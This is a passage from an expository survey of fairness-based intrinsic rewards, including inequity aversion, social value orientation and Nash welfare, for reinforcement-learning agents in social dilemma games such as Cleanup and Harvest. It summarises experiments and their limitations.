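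Guilt lowers the free rider's line to 10 + (4 − 2.5β)x. As β increases, the left end of the line stays fixed and the right end drops, meeting the contributors' line at x = 4 when β = 0.6, the threshold in Fehr and Schmidt's model. So guilt reduces the temptation to exploit a cooperative group, but it does nothing when everyone else is free riding, because nobody then earns less than the free rider.

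Envy on its own lowers the contributors' line to 4 + 4x − 2.5α(4 − x), and the line falls furthest where free riders are most numerous. As in the economic model, envy helps only through fines, which pull the defectors' line down. (The appendix swaps the two letters, so that α stands for guilt and β for envy.)

The argument assumes that the fines fall on defectors. The preference doesn't guarantee this, since an envious agent gains from fining anyone far enough ahead, including a cooperator who has done well recently. The straight lines are also a simplification, and one reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues was confused about why they made sense. In Harvest, where taking the last apple can kill a patch, there is little reason to expect payoffs to rise evenly with the number of cooperators. The argument is best read as an illustration of how envy and guilt could work, and the experiments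 have to test whether they do.

Guilt or fines may also help sustain cooperation because agents learn by trial and error. An agent defects clumsily while it is still learning how. If guilt or fines have already reduced the reward for defecting, its early attempts may earn less than cooperating would, and a group that starts out cooperative may never discover that skilled defection would have earned more.

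In *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues (2018) treat the long lag between free riding and its harm as the central difficulty. An agent that leaves the river for the orchard earns apples at once, while the waste builds up gradually and apples become scarcer later. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma "intertemporal" if defecting is always the best policy over a short enough horizon. Credit assignment is hard in such a game because many other things happen between the defection and the smaller harvest.

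Inequality appears much sooner than the harm. A guilty agent that stops cleaning the river starts losing reward as soon as it pulls ahead. Envy works less directly. The cooperators lose reward while another agent over-harvests, so they punish it with the beam, and it loses 50 points of reward soon after the offence. Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system" and compare its effect to operant conditioning, in which prompt rewards and punishments shape an animal's behaviour. An agent trained this way does not need to predict the long-term consequences of its actions.

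### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

The experiments used groups of five A3C agents and tested guilt and envy separately. Selfish agents trained with the same algorithm did badly in both games. The results for the others depended heavily on which preference went with which game:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Much more cleaning and a higher collective return, if enough agents are guilty | A small improvement when all five are guilty |
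| Envy | No improvement | A much larger improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In the guilty groups that solved Cleanup, two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. All five had the same preference, so the agents settled into these roles during training rather than being assigned them by the designers.

Cleaning is a good way to reduce guilt because it produces apples that others can eat. An agent that is ahead could also close the gap by eating less, but then it would give up apples and nobody would gain. According to Hughes and colleagues, agents quickly learn by trial and error that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce the penalty.

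The remedy works only if enough of the group is guilty, probably because the guilt term in the formula penalizes an agent only for being ahead of others. It does not otherwise reward the agent when others do well. If one guilty agent cleans while four selfish ones stay in the orchard, the selfish agents eat the new apples and the cleaner soon falls behind them. Its guilt term is then zero, so it has no more reason to clean than a selfish agent has.

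Envy fails in Cleanup because fining a free rider doesn't get the river clean. An agent that keeps losing 50 in the orchard may learn to avoid the orchard or the agent with the beam, but neither teaches it to clean the river. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that fines may push agents to try new behaviour, but add that fines don't make cleaning itself more attractive.

In Harvest, agents need to hold back from eating, so a fine for eating discourages the behavior that damages the orchard. A single envious agent was enough to fine defectors and keep the orchard going, but every hit takes 51 from the group's total. Hughes and colleagues call the method "grossly inefficient" and say that the group loses huge amounts to fines, which is presumably why they plot apples eaten separately from the collective return. They compare this to laboratory experiments on people, including those of Fehr and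 Gächter, where punishment sustains contributions but is costly to the group.

Guilt helps only slightly in Harvest because an agent's lead is a poor measure of the harm it is doing. An agent in the middle of a dense patch can eat quickly and pull far ahead without slowing regrowth much, whereas an agent that takes the last apple in a patch destroys all the patch's future growth for a reward of just 1. Hughes and colleagues similarly call guilt a noisy signal here because it depends on the constantly changing arrangement of apples.

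The same objection applies to envy, though they don't press it. An envious agent also sees only who has been eating, and by the formula it has as much reason to fine a careful agent in a rich patch as a reckless one in a poor patch. Envy may work in Harvest simply because fining fast eaters makes everyone eat less. If so, the envious agent is punishing success in general, and its fines are not evidence of a norm against over-harvesting. The orchard survived for a comparably crude reason in the earlier experiments of Perolat and colleagues, where agents kept knocking each other out of the game.

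Hughes and colleagues also compare the need for many agents that are averse to getting more than others with Blake and colleagues' finding that children in only some societies come to reject getting more than a partner. The comparison is loose because Blake and colleagues did not examine how well those societies manage shared resources.

### Delaying the penalty

If inequity aversion helps only by changing payoffs, it should matter little when the penalty arrives. Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the intrinsic reward, so that agents received penalties for the same kinds of inequality, but some time after it arose. They tested guilt in Cleanup, where they measured collective return, and envy in Harvest, where they counted the apples eaten.

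In both games, the delay removed the benefit. Payoffs alone do not easily explain this, because postponing a penalty changes an agent's total for the episode only slightly. Discounting reduces the weight of a late penalty, but with γ at 0.99, a delay of about 70 steps is needed to halve that weight. The result therefore supports the view that prompt penalties help agents with credit assignment.

The delay makes it harder for an envious agent to learn to use the beam, since fining someone no longer quickly reduces the agent's envy penalty. Even if the agent does learn, it may fine others after they have stopped over-harvesting or moved to a patch where eating does no harm. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the signal must coincide with over-consumption for effective policing to develop.

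However, a late penalty can be worse than none, because it discourages whatever the agent is doing when it arrives. An agent might free ride, go back to the river and only then be penalised for having been ahead. The experiment therefore shows that inequity aversion stops working when its timing is wrong, but not how much of the original gain came from speed and how much from the change in payoffs. It also doesn't show that inequality is a particularly good basis for a warning. A prompt penalty for eating in sparse areas might do better in Harvest, although a designer would have to know in advance which behaviour was harmful. Inequity aversion is attractive because the same formula applies to any game with individual rewards.

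### Three games with buttons

Hughes and colleagues built three small two-player games, based on the dictator game, to check that agents with smoothed rewards still behave as Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts. The players are in separate rooms and eat apples. They can affect each other only by pressing a button, and each episode ends when all the apples are gone.

In Dictate apples, all the apples start in the left room. At any time, the left player can press a button that moves every apple it has not yet eaten to the right room, so it can choose any split by deciding how many to eat before pressing. In Give apples, the left player starts with twice as many apples as the right player, and its button creates extra apples in the right room without reducing its own supply. In Take apples, the left player again starts with twice as many, but the right player has the button, which destroys any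 apples the left player has not yet eaten.

A selfish agent gains nothing from pressing any of these buttons, and the selfish A3C agents did not press them. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in Give apples and Dictate apples, even though pressing in Dictate apples could only reduce their own harvest. Envious agents pressed in Take apples, destroying apples they could never have eaten.

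These results show that the step-by-step version of the formula produces the same kind of behavior as the original, but they are weaker evidence that the agents resemble people. The agents with the guilt term gave apples away, as most people give money in dictator experiments, but economists included that term to account for such choices. Envy only wastes food in Take apples, though it happened to protect the orchard in Harvest.

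### How far the results carry

Another reviewer thought the results looked cherry-picked and doubted that inequity aversion would help beyond selected games and settings. Later experiments partly support this doubt. Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in Harvest with a different algorithm, deep Q-learning, and with a time-out beam instead of a fining beam. With α = 3 and β = 0.05, inequity-averse agents again outperformed selfish ones, so the benefit in Harvest does not depend on A3C or on fines of 50. But they also found that the method can go wrong when some agents earn more per apple than others.

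Inequity aversion has done worse in other experiments. In a version of Harvest with seven agents, Mohamed and colleagues found that agents of the same design almost stopped harvesting or fired their beams at one another. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs in a hard version of Cleanup, and both agents became cleaners in only two runs out of ten. The Harvest failures may be partly due to an envy term a hundred times stronger than people's. A small change in the map, the number of agents or the algorithm could take a group from occasional fines to constant ones.

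Part of the problem in Cleanup is that smoothed rewards reflect only the past. Mohamed and colleagues point out that an agent that has just cleaned the river seems to be doing badly, although apples are about to grow for it. Its co-players may then be penalised for a lead that is about to disappear. Wei and colleagues similarly object that using past outcomes instead of predictions causes trouble in games with a lot of chance, where a lead may reflect luck.

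Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit. Guilt gives an agent a reason to share a lead but no defence against co-players who simply take what it provides. This matters little if a designer controls every agent, but one reviewer asked why such a designer wouldn't train them all on the group's joint reward. Hughes and colleagues answer in the published paper that doing so is ineffective because of the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent learns to do little because its teammates' work earns it the same reward. If the designer controls only some of the agents, exploitability is a serious defect, and the reviewer suggested that guilt might then be a bad idea. The reviewer also wanted to see what each type of agent earns in mixed groups, since a preference that leaves its owner with less reward than selfish neighbours would be unlikely to spread by evolution.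 Envy looks safer in this respect because one envious agent can change how the others behave, but that agent loses reward with every fine it imposes, while the whole group shares the surviving orchard.

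## Fairness between unequal agents

Inequity aversion treats equal rewards as the ideal. Other formulas have other ideals, and these can differ greatly when agents have unequal opportunities. In the game Coins, a green agent and a red agent collect green and red coins. An agent gains 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, gave one agent a large advantage by making 15 of every 16 coins green.

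If each agent takes only its own colour, green gets 15 and red gets 1 for every 16 coins. Each green coin that red takes instead raises red's score by 1 and lowers green's by 3, since green loses both the coin and the penalty. How many red should take depends on what the designer wants to maximise:

| What the designer maximises | Green coins that red takes | Green's score | Red's score | Total |
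|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| The product of the scores | 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| The lower score | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Maximising the product is the same as maximising the geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives the last row if red has any envy and a guilt parameter β above 0.25. Red then keeps taking green coins until the scores are level, and stops because one more coin would earn it 1 point but put it 4 points ahead. Equality reduces the pair's total from 16 points to 9, and the rules of the game don't determine whether it is worth that loss.

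### A target for the ratio

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preference about how to divide rewards between themselves and others. According to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), prosocial people maximise collective welfare, altruistic people maximise what others get, and competitive people maximise their own lead. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed the preference as an angle. If eᵢ is an agent's own smoothed reward and ē is the average smoothed reward of its co-players, then

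θᵢ = arctan(ē / eᵢ) and uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θᵢ|,

where θ* is the agent's target angle and w sets how much the target matters. With a target of 45°, the agent wants to earn as much as the average co-player. With a target of 90°, it wants the others to get everything. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° individualistic, but by the formula they are slightly worse than selfish, because they lose reward whenever anyone else earns something.

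An agent with a smoothed reward of 2 whose co-players average 1 has an angle of about 27°, which is 18° short of equality. If everyone earned ten times as much, the angle would stay the same, but the gap that inequity aversion penalises would be ten times larger. The angle depends only on the co-players' average, so four co-players with 1 each give the same angle as one with 4 and three with nothing.

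McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode of Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Agents in uniform populations all had the same target angle, while those in mixed populations had targets scattered around a mean, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°.

| Population | Harvest: return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
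|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When all the agents aimed for equality, they earned almost nothing in Cleanup. This makes sense because equal shares of a tiny harvest meet a 45° target as well as equal shares of a large one.

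The uniform altruists all wanted other agents to eat the apples, but some of them had to do it. Most of the agents did the work, while a few specialised in collecting the rewards, against their own preferences. The total reward was high, but it was divided very unequally.

Mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much as the altruists in Cleanup, and their earnings were far more evenly distributed. In Harvest they earned less than the altruists but were again much more equal. Across all populations, the median agent did better in mixed ones, with 27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

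McKee and colleagues attribute the benefit to diverse preferences. They may be right, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the benefit could come from agents being very generous while still wanting some apples for themselves. Comparing populations with the same mean but different amounts of scatter is a better test. In Harvest, more scatter went with a slightly higher median return when the mean was high, but Cleanup showed no significant effect of this kind. The evidence for strong but incomplete altruism is therefore better than the evidence for diversity itself.

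In the two mixed populations that the researchers examined closely, an agent's target predicted its behaviour. Agents with higher, more generous targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from others. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and left for the river while apples were still in view.

### Altruism and fairness in one formula

The angle combines two things that could vary separately: how much an agent cares about others and how much it dislikes inequality. Wei and colleagues gave each its own parameter. For two agents, the utility is

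u = (s Rₛₑₗf^ρ + (1 − s) Rₒₜₕₑᵣ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where s is the weight on the agent's own return. (Wei and colleagues write α for s, but it has nothing to do with envy.) Economists call this a constant-elasticity function. At ρ = 1 it is a weighted sum, so inequality in itself does not matter. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted geometric mean, and as ρ goes to minus infinity only the lower return counts. (The paper describes ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but by the formula this is ρ = 1.) For negative returns, the method applies the function to gains and losses separately and subtracts one result from the other.

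In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues chose s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. If the number of apples were fixed, the preferred split for an agent with these values would be 26% for itself and 74% for its partner. This corresponds to a social value orientation of about 71°, close to the mean at which McKee and colleagues' mixed populations did best. The comparison is rough because the number of apples in Cleanup depends on the agents' actions.

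R is the discounted reward an agent collects from the current step onwards. An agent that cleans the river therefore gets credit for the apples both agents eat afterwards, which smoothed rewards don't include.

The main test was the hard version of Cleanup for two agents, in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. Wei and colleagues counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. With the new utility, both agents became cleaners in nine runs out of ten, compared with two for inequity aversion. When agents learned from their own reward or from the group's average, one cleaned and the other free-rode in every run. Pairs with the new utility earned about 310 per episode, compared with 180 for agents trained on the group's average and 140 for inequity-averse ones. The lead was smaller when the beam always worked, with both agents cleaning in six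 runs, compared with three for inequity aversion.

Wei and colleagues then varied one parameter at a time in Cleanup. Lowering s from 0.9 to 0.1 made the agents more altruistic. They cleaned the river more and shared the work more evenly, but when s became very low, both the work and the rewards became very unequal, as had happened with McKee and colleagues' altruists. Lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 made the agents more averse to inequality, which barely changed the total amount of cleaning but evened out the work and the rewards.

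In Harvest, a dislike of inequality had little effect, since equality was at least 0.88 for every method that Wei and colleagues tried, but stronger altruism prevented the harvest from declining late in training. The comparison with other methods in Harvest used only one random seed, so it is much weaker evidence than the ten runs in Cleanup.

Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tend not to punish free riders. The formula may explain this, since an agent with s = 0.3 gives more weight to its partner's return than to its own, so a fine of 50 would hurt the agent that imposes it. A group of such agents, like a group of guilty ones, would probably be easy to exploit. These agents differ from inequity-averse ones both in giving weight to the other's return and in looking ahead, so it is hard to tell which change produced the good results.

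### When the same conduct pays differently

All the experiments so far used agents with identical rewards and abilities. An agent that earned more than its neighbours had usually worked less or taken more, so a gap in earnings was some evidence of selfish behaviour. Demir and colleagues point out that this inference fails when agents earn different amounts for the same behaviour.

They give the example of two prisoners in the usual dilemma, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma for both. In the table, the first-time offender comes first in each pair:

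| First-time offender, repeat offender | Years in prison | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Cooperates, defects | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |
| Defects, cooperates | 0, 8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | 2, 7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Suppose the repeat offender is envious and compares raw sentences. If both prisoners cooperate, the repeat offender serves six years, five more than the other prisoner, for a utility of −6 − 5α. If the repeat offender defects instead, the sentence is five years and the gap is two, for a utility of −5 − 2α. Defecting is therefore better by 1 without envy and by 4 when α = 1. Guilt has no effect on the repeat offender, who is behind in every outcome. Inequity aversion thus makes the disadvantaged prisoner much more likely to defect. Raw sentences are also misleading because a betrayed first-time offender, who serves three years, appears better off than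 the betrayer, who serves five.

Demir and colleagues address this by scoring each agent against its own possible outcomes. The normalised score is the distance from the agent's worst outcome to its actual one, divided by the distance between its worst and its best. For the repeat offender, six years scores (8 − 6) / (8 − 5) = 0.67. The first-time offender's one year scores (3 − 1) / (3 − 0), which is also 0.67. Mutual cooperation therefore produces neither envy nor guilt, and when one prisoner betrays the other, the betrayer has the higher score. If the prisoners' own payoffs are also normalised, a β above one third makes cooperation worthwhile when the other cooperates.

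Normalisation here removes the five extra years from the comparison. That is appropriate for judging how the prisoners treated each other, but someone might object to the extra years themselves, which the normalised scores don't reflect.

### Low earners in Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues built unequal versions of both games. In Coins, one agent got 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5, and the penalties for taking the wrong colour differed in the same proportion. In Harvest, five of the ten agents got 0.5 per apple and the other five 1.5. Two further versions kept rewards equal but gave some agents a stronger action. In Harvest, five agents had a time-out beam with a wider radius. In Coins, when one particular agent took a coin of the wrong colour, only coins of that agent's own colour appeared for the next 25 steps.

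When rewards in Coins were unequal, selfish agents took every coin they could reach, and their average return went to zero. Inequity aversion helped somewhat, though the high-reward agent in particular still had trouble cooperating. Social value orientation with a target of 45° helped only a little.

In Harvest, inequity aversion made the low-reward agents stop moving, and the high-reward agents ate the remaining apples. This is less surprising given the size of the penalty. With Demir and colleagues' settings, if all ten agents eat at the same steady rate, each low-reward agent loses about 30 times as much to envy as it earns from apples. To catch up, it would have to eat three times as fast as a high-reward agent.

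Social value orientation produced higher returns in Harvest, and the low-reward agents kept moving. But the high-reward agents spent more time knocked out of play, even though both types fired their beams equally often. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting high-reward ones, since removing them narrows the reward gap. This is plausible, but they report only how often each type fired and how long each was out of play, so some of the hits could have come from other high-reward agents. Either way, agents that earned more per apple were more likely to be attacked, regardless of how carefully they harvested.

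### Three repairs

Demir and colleagues made three changes to both methods:

- They normalised each agent's smoothed reward, using the lowest and highest values that the agent had reached so far.
- They multiplied each agent's social weights by a number φ that depends on its type. Agents with more influence on the environment were supposed to get a higher φ and so be held to a stricter standard.
- They let agents compare themselves directly only with those in view. For the rest, an agent copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see.

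With these changes, both inequity-averse agents in the unequal Coins game learned to collect only their own colour. In Harvest, the low-reward agents went back to harvesting, and the two types spent similar amounts of time out of play. The changes also helped when agents differed in their actions. Ordinary inequity aversion had widened the gap between agents with wide beams and those with normal beams, and the modified version removed that gap.

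The experiments tested the three changes together, so they don't show how much each one contributed. Normalisation probably did little in the game with wide beams, where the two types had similar reward ranges. The improvement there more likely came from the weights or the local comparisons.

### Who sets the scale

The reward ranges come from experience, so a designer does not have to work out each agent's best and worst outcomes. However, an agent that has never learned to harvest well has a low maximum, so a poor harvest looks like a success. An unlucky extreme can also distort the range. In a game with fines of 50, a single fine could leave an agent with a range of about −50 to 5. A smoothed reward of 0 would then score 0.91, and the agent would look well off even when it was eating nothing. Demir and colleagues avoided this in Harvest because their beam imposes time-outs instead of fines.

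The weights φ are more arbitrary, since the researchers set them by hand. For inequity aversion in Harvest, φ was 4 for low-reward and standard agents and 6 for high-reward agents and those with wide beams. In Coins, it was 4 for the low-reward agent and 12 for the high-reward one. It was 13.5 for a standard agent but 8 for the agent whose action changed which coins appeared. These last two values conflict with the principle that more influence should bring more responsibility. Some of the weights may simply compensate for normalisation, which shrinks the gaps between agents but leaves their own rewards unchanged. Demir and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn the weights, though a designer would still have to choose the learning objective.

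Another approach leaves the agents selfish and adds a principal that decides how to share what they collect. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026), a learning principal offers two agents of unequal, hidden ability the same percentage of what they collect and keeps the rest. When the principal was selfish, total wealth fell to 3.4. When it also lost reward for differences in wealth, total wealth rose to 45.5 and equality rose to 0.99.

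But the principal included itself among the parties to be made equal, so it ended up with roughly a third of the wealth. The poorest party got 14.7. Without a principal, the total was almost the same and the poorer agent got 18.0. The contract scored nearly perfectly on equality, but both agents would probably have been better off without it.

### Fairness as the group's objective

Nash welfare, the product of all agents' returns, avoids the need to set reward ranges. If one agent's apples counted double, the product would double for every possible division, so the best division would stay the same. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) also recommends Nash welfare because it penalizes very unequal outcomes less harshly than a rule based only on the worst-off agent's return.

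The choice of measure affects which agents look successful. In five-agent Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive method collected about 1,530 apples but left its poorest agent with nothing, while two agents did 96% of the cleaning. Its Nash welfare was 70. A version of inequity aversion that estimates co-players' rewards collected 12% fewer apples, but each agent got about a fifth of them and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and its Nash welfare was 270.

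Mohamed and colleagues also made apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents. For a fixed number of apples, the total return would be highest if those two agents got them all. Returns would be equal if each of the two got half as many apples as each of the others. Nash welfare would be highest if all five got the same number. With every method tried, both kinds of agent ate about the same number of apples, so the two ended with about twice the return of the others. This matches the division with the highest Nash welfare, but probably only because the agents were equally good at collecting apples.

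Maximising Nash welfare is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the returns. This objective is called proportional fairness, and engineers first used it to share capacity in telecommunications networks. A division is proportionally fair if, under any alternative, the agents' percentage gains and losses would add up to zero or less. The 9 and 3 in the opening example meet this test because another coin for red would raise its score by a third and cut green's by a third, so the changes cancel out.

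Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, trained agents to maximise

log Vᵢ + q Σⱼ log Vⱼ,

where V is an agent's expected return, the sum runs over its co-players, and q sets how altruistic the agent is. An increase in someone's return then counts in inverse proportion to what that agent already expects. One more apple for an agent expecting 2 counts five times as much as one for an agent expecting 10.

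For a two-player dilemma, they show that mutual cooperation is stable if q is at least (log T − log R) / (log R − log S). In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, adding 1 to each payoff so that the logarithms are defined gives a threshold of 0.16. Adding 10 instead gives 0.28, although adding a constant doesn't change either player's incentive to cooperate or defect. The designer therefore no longer has to choose a scale for each agent, but must choose where zero lies. The method also requires positive rewards, which rules out large fines unless the designer adds a constant to every reward.

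In Cleanup with seven agents and short episodes of 100 steps, groups with q = 1 collected about 120 apples, against about 40 for groups trained on the total reward, in which only two agents learned to harvest. Moderate altruism worked better still, and q = 0.7 gave the best results. Xu and colleagues note that apples grew back so fast in their version that seven agents put little pressure on the supply, so the method has not yet been tested under real scarcity in Cleanup.

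Their algorithm had no guarantee of reaching a stable outcome. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), agents update their policies one after another in small steps, each accounting for the changes already made. In the idealised version, the group's objective never falls, and the policies approach a point where no agent could improve the objective by changing only its own policy. The objective uses the same kind of curve as Wei and colleagues' utility, with α equal to 1 − ρ. Raising α generally made the division more equal, but training became unstable when α exceeded 1 because so much depended on the worst learner. In Cleanup, agents trained with the practical algorithms collected barely more apples than agents trained to maximise the total reward, and the earlier method without guarantees seemed to do better.

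Kim and Sycara keep the agent's own return and the group's average as separate goals. At each update, the algorithm computes a policy change that would improve each goal. If the two changes are compatible, it mixes them. If they conflict, it uses the change for the goal with the lower current value, after removing the part that would harm the other goal. So an agent doing worse than average prioritizes its own return, and one doing better prioritizes the group's. Kim and Sycara prove that the two values eventually meet if conflicts keep recurring, but admit that conflicts may not keep recurring in practice.

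In four-agent Cleanup, this method collected about as much reward as training on the group's average reward and cut the Gini coefficient from 0.56 to 0.22. Agents trained with inequity aversion failed to learn there, but the formula Kim and Sycara print for it compares rewards at each step without smoothing, which would put those agents at a serious disadvantage.

In the unfair Coins game, the two agents ended with nearly identical returns, so the green agent had given up much of its advantage. With Demir and colleagues' normalisation, each agent would probably keep to its own colour instead and do well by its own standard, and green would earn about fifteen times as much as red.

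## When agents cannot see one another's rewards

Almost every fairness method described so far requires agents to see their co-players' rewards. The agents of Hughes and colleagues use these rewards to calculate envy and guilt during training and as an input when choosing actions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) rebuilt these agents for a small version of Cleanup in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. They gave each network a list of everyone's smoothed rewards along with the picture of the map, so each agent needs the list even after training ends.

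A simulator can give each agent a list of the others' rewards, but people never have such a list. Mohamed and colleagues point out that cars from rival manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Demir and colleagues' agents compare rewards only locally, but this only partly avoids the problem because they still read the rewards of any agent in view.

Access to co-players' rewards seems to matter more in some games than in others. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five agents with and without this access. In Cleanup, agents with a social value orientation, which read their co-players' rewards at every step, earned more than agents rewarded for exploring or for influencing others. The gap was small in Harvest.

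One solution is to replace fairness with a different preference. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what their co-players do. At each step, an agent calculates how a co-player's likely next action would have changed if the agent had acted differently, and it receives more reward for a larger change. In one version, each agent learned to predict its co-players from their actions alone. Those groups scored higher than inequity-averse groups in Cleanup (392 against 275) but lower in Harvest (588 against 750). Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways. Agents could also learn from the punishments they see others receive. Mohamed and colleagues instead keep inequity aversion and estimate the rewards that agents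 cannot see.

### Judging others by one's own experience

The method resembles imagining oneself in someone else's place. During training, each agent receives the observations and actions of all its co-players, but only its own rewards. It then does the following:

1. It learns a model of its own reward. A network takes what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw next, and predicts the reward it received. The agent keeps up to 2,048 of its past rewarded steps for practice, so that one that only cleans doesn't forget what an apple is worth.
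2. It applies this model to its co-players. Every observation is centred on the agent that made it, so eating an apple looks much the same from any agent's position.
3. It adds up the estimates for each co-player with the usual formula for smoothed rewards.
4. It adds a forecast of how well each agent will do next.

The forecast comes from the agent's own critic. Agent i's score for agent j is

xᵢⱼ(t) = êᵢⱼ(t) + wγVᵢ(oⱼ(t + 1)), with w = (1 − γ) / (1 − γλ),

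where ê is the smoothed reward calculated from estimates, oⱼ is what agent j observes, and Vᵢ is the value that agent i's critic gives to being in that position. The factor w puts past and future on the same scale. Take an agent that eats one apple every five steps, with γ at 0.99 and γλ at 0.9. Its smoothed reward settles at about 2. Its future apples are worth about 20 after discounting, and w is 0.1, so the forecast is also about 2. The scores x then replace the smoothed rewards in the inequity-aversion formula.

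Mohamed and colleagues added the forecast so that an agent that has just cleaned the river no longer appears worse off. But an agent also adds a forecast to its own score, so the gap between its score and the cleaner's narrows only if the agent's critic assigns a higher value to the cleaner's position than to the agent's own. The critic predicts future envy and guilt penalties as well as apples. The forecast clearly affects behaviour, but this explanation of how it does so, though plausible, has not been tested.

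### In the reward or in the policy update

The comparison between agents can enter the learning process in two places. Hughes and colleagues add it to the reward, so the critic learns to predict envy and guilt penalties, and the agent learns to avoid situations that lead to them.

The alternative is to leave the reward alone and change the policy update. Mohamed and colleagues replace the advantage A, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted, with a weighted sum of the agent's own A and similar scores for its co-players. The agent calculates those scores with its own reward model and critic. The score of each co-player that the agent is ahead of has a weight of β/(N − 1), the score of each one it is behind has a weight of −α/(N − 1), and the agent's own A has a weight of 1 minus the sum of the other weights.

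Suppose an agent is ahead of all four co-players, with β = 0.5. Its own score has a weight of 0.5, and each co-player's score has a weight of 0.125. When the agent eats another apple, its own score rises and the others' scores barely change, so the update still favours eating, but less strongly. Nothing in the agent's return penalises its lead, so it has no incentive to give the lead up. With guilt in the reward, the penalty grows with every apple by which the agent is ahead.

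The policy update works better with a purely benevolent preference. A benevolent agent adds the average of its co-players' scores to its own. If it strips a patch in Harvest, its critic estimates a lower value because the others are now worse off, and the action that did the damage gets less credit.

The results mostly support this distinction. Agents with inequity aversion in the policy update earned nothing in one game and no more than selfish agents in another. In three-agent Cleanup, however, they collected 689 apples and the poorest agent got 209, while agents with inequity aversion in the reward, using the forecast, collected 664 and the poorest got 160. So inequity aversion can work in the policy update, but it worked reliably only in the reward.

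### Results in three games

Mohamed and colleagues trained every agent as an independent learner with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic method that limits how much the policy changes at each update. They chose the settings for each method using three random seeds, then trained new agents using eight other seeds. In the main experiments, every agent saw the whole map.

The simplest game was Escape Room, which Yang and colleagues had introduced. Each of five agents can go to a lever or a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1, and if at least three agents pull it at once, every agent at the door gains 10. The best possible total is 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. Selfish agents earned about zero. Inequity-averse agents reached 17 with either true or estimated rewards.

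But the same three agents took the loss in every episode. Smoothed rewards restart with each episode, so the penalty does not depend on who took the loss last time. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, and reduced the gains of an agent that had been ahead. The agents then shared the lever in all eight runs, and the poorest gained 1.3 per episode instead of losing 1. The total fell to 13.1 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step about 35% of the time, and exactly three did so in 18% of episodes, as expected if they chose independently.

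The table gives the results for five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. "Poorest" is the return of the agent that earned least.

| Preference | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (selfish) | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolence, estimates in the update | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
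| Inequity aversion, estimates in the update | 590 | 40 | 212 | 27 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and forecast in the reward | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Cleanup, the most productive group was benevolent agents that saw one another's true rewards. The most equal group was inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards and the forecast. In this group, the two poorest agents did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% if the work had been shared equally. The difference in total production between the two groups could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap, but the difference in the poorest agent's reward is far too large to be chance.

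Agents with estimated rewards collected more apples than inequity-averse agents with true rewards, which collected 964, but this advantage is probably due to the forecast that only the agents with estimates had. The forecast roughly doubled their harvest, so without it they would have collected fewer apples than the agents with true rewards.

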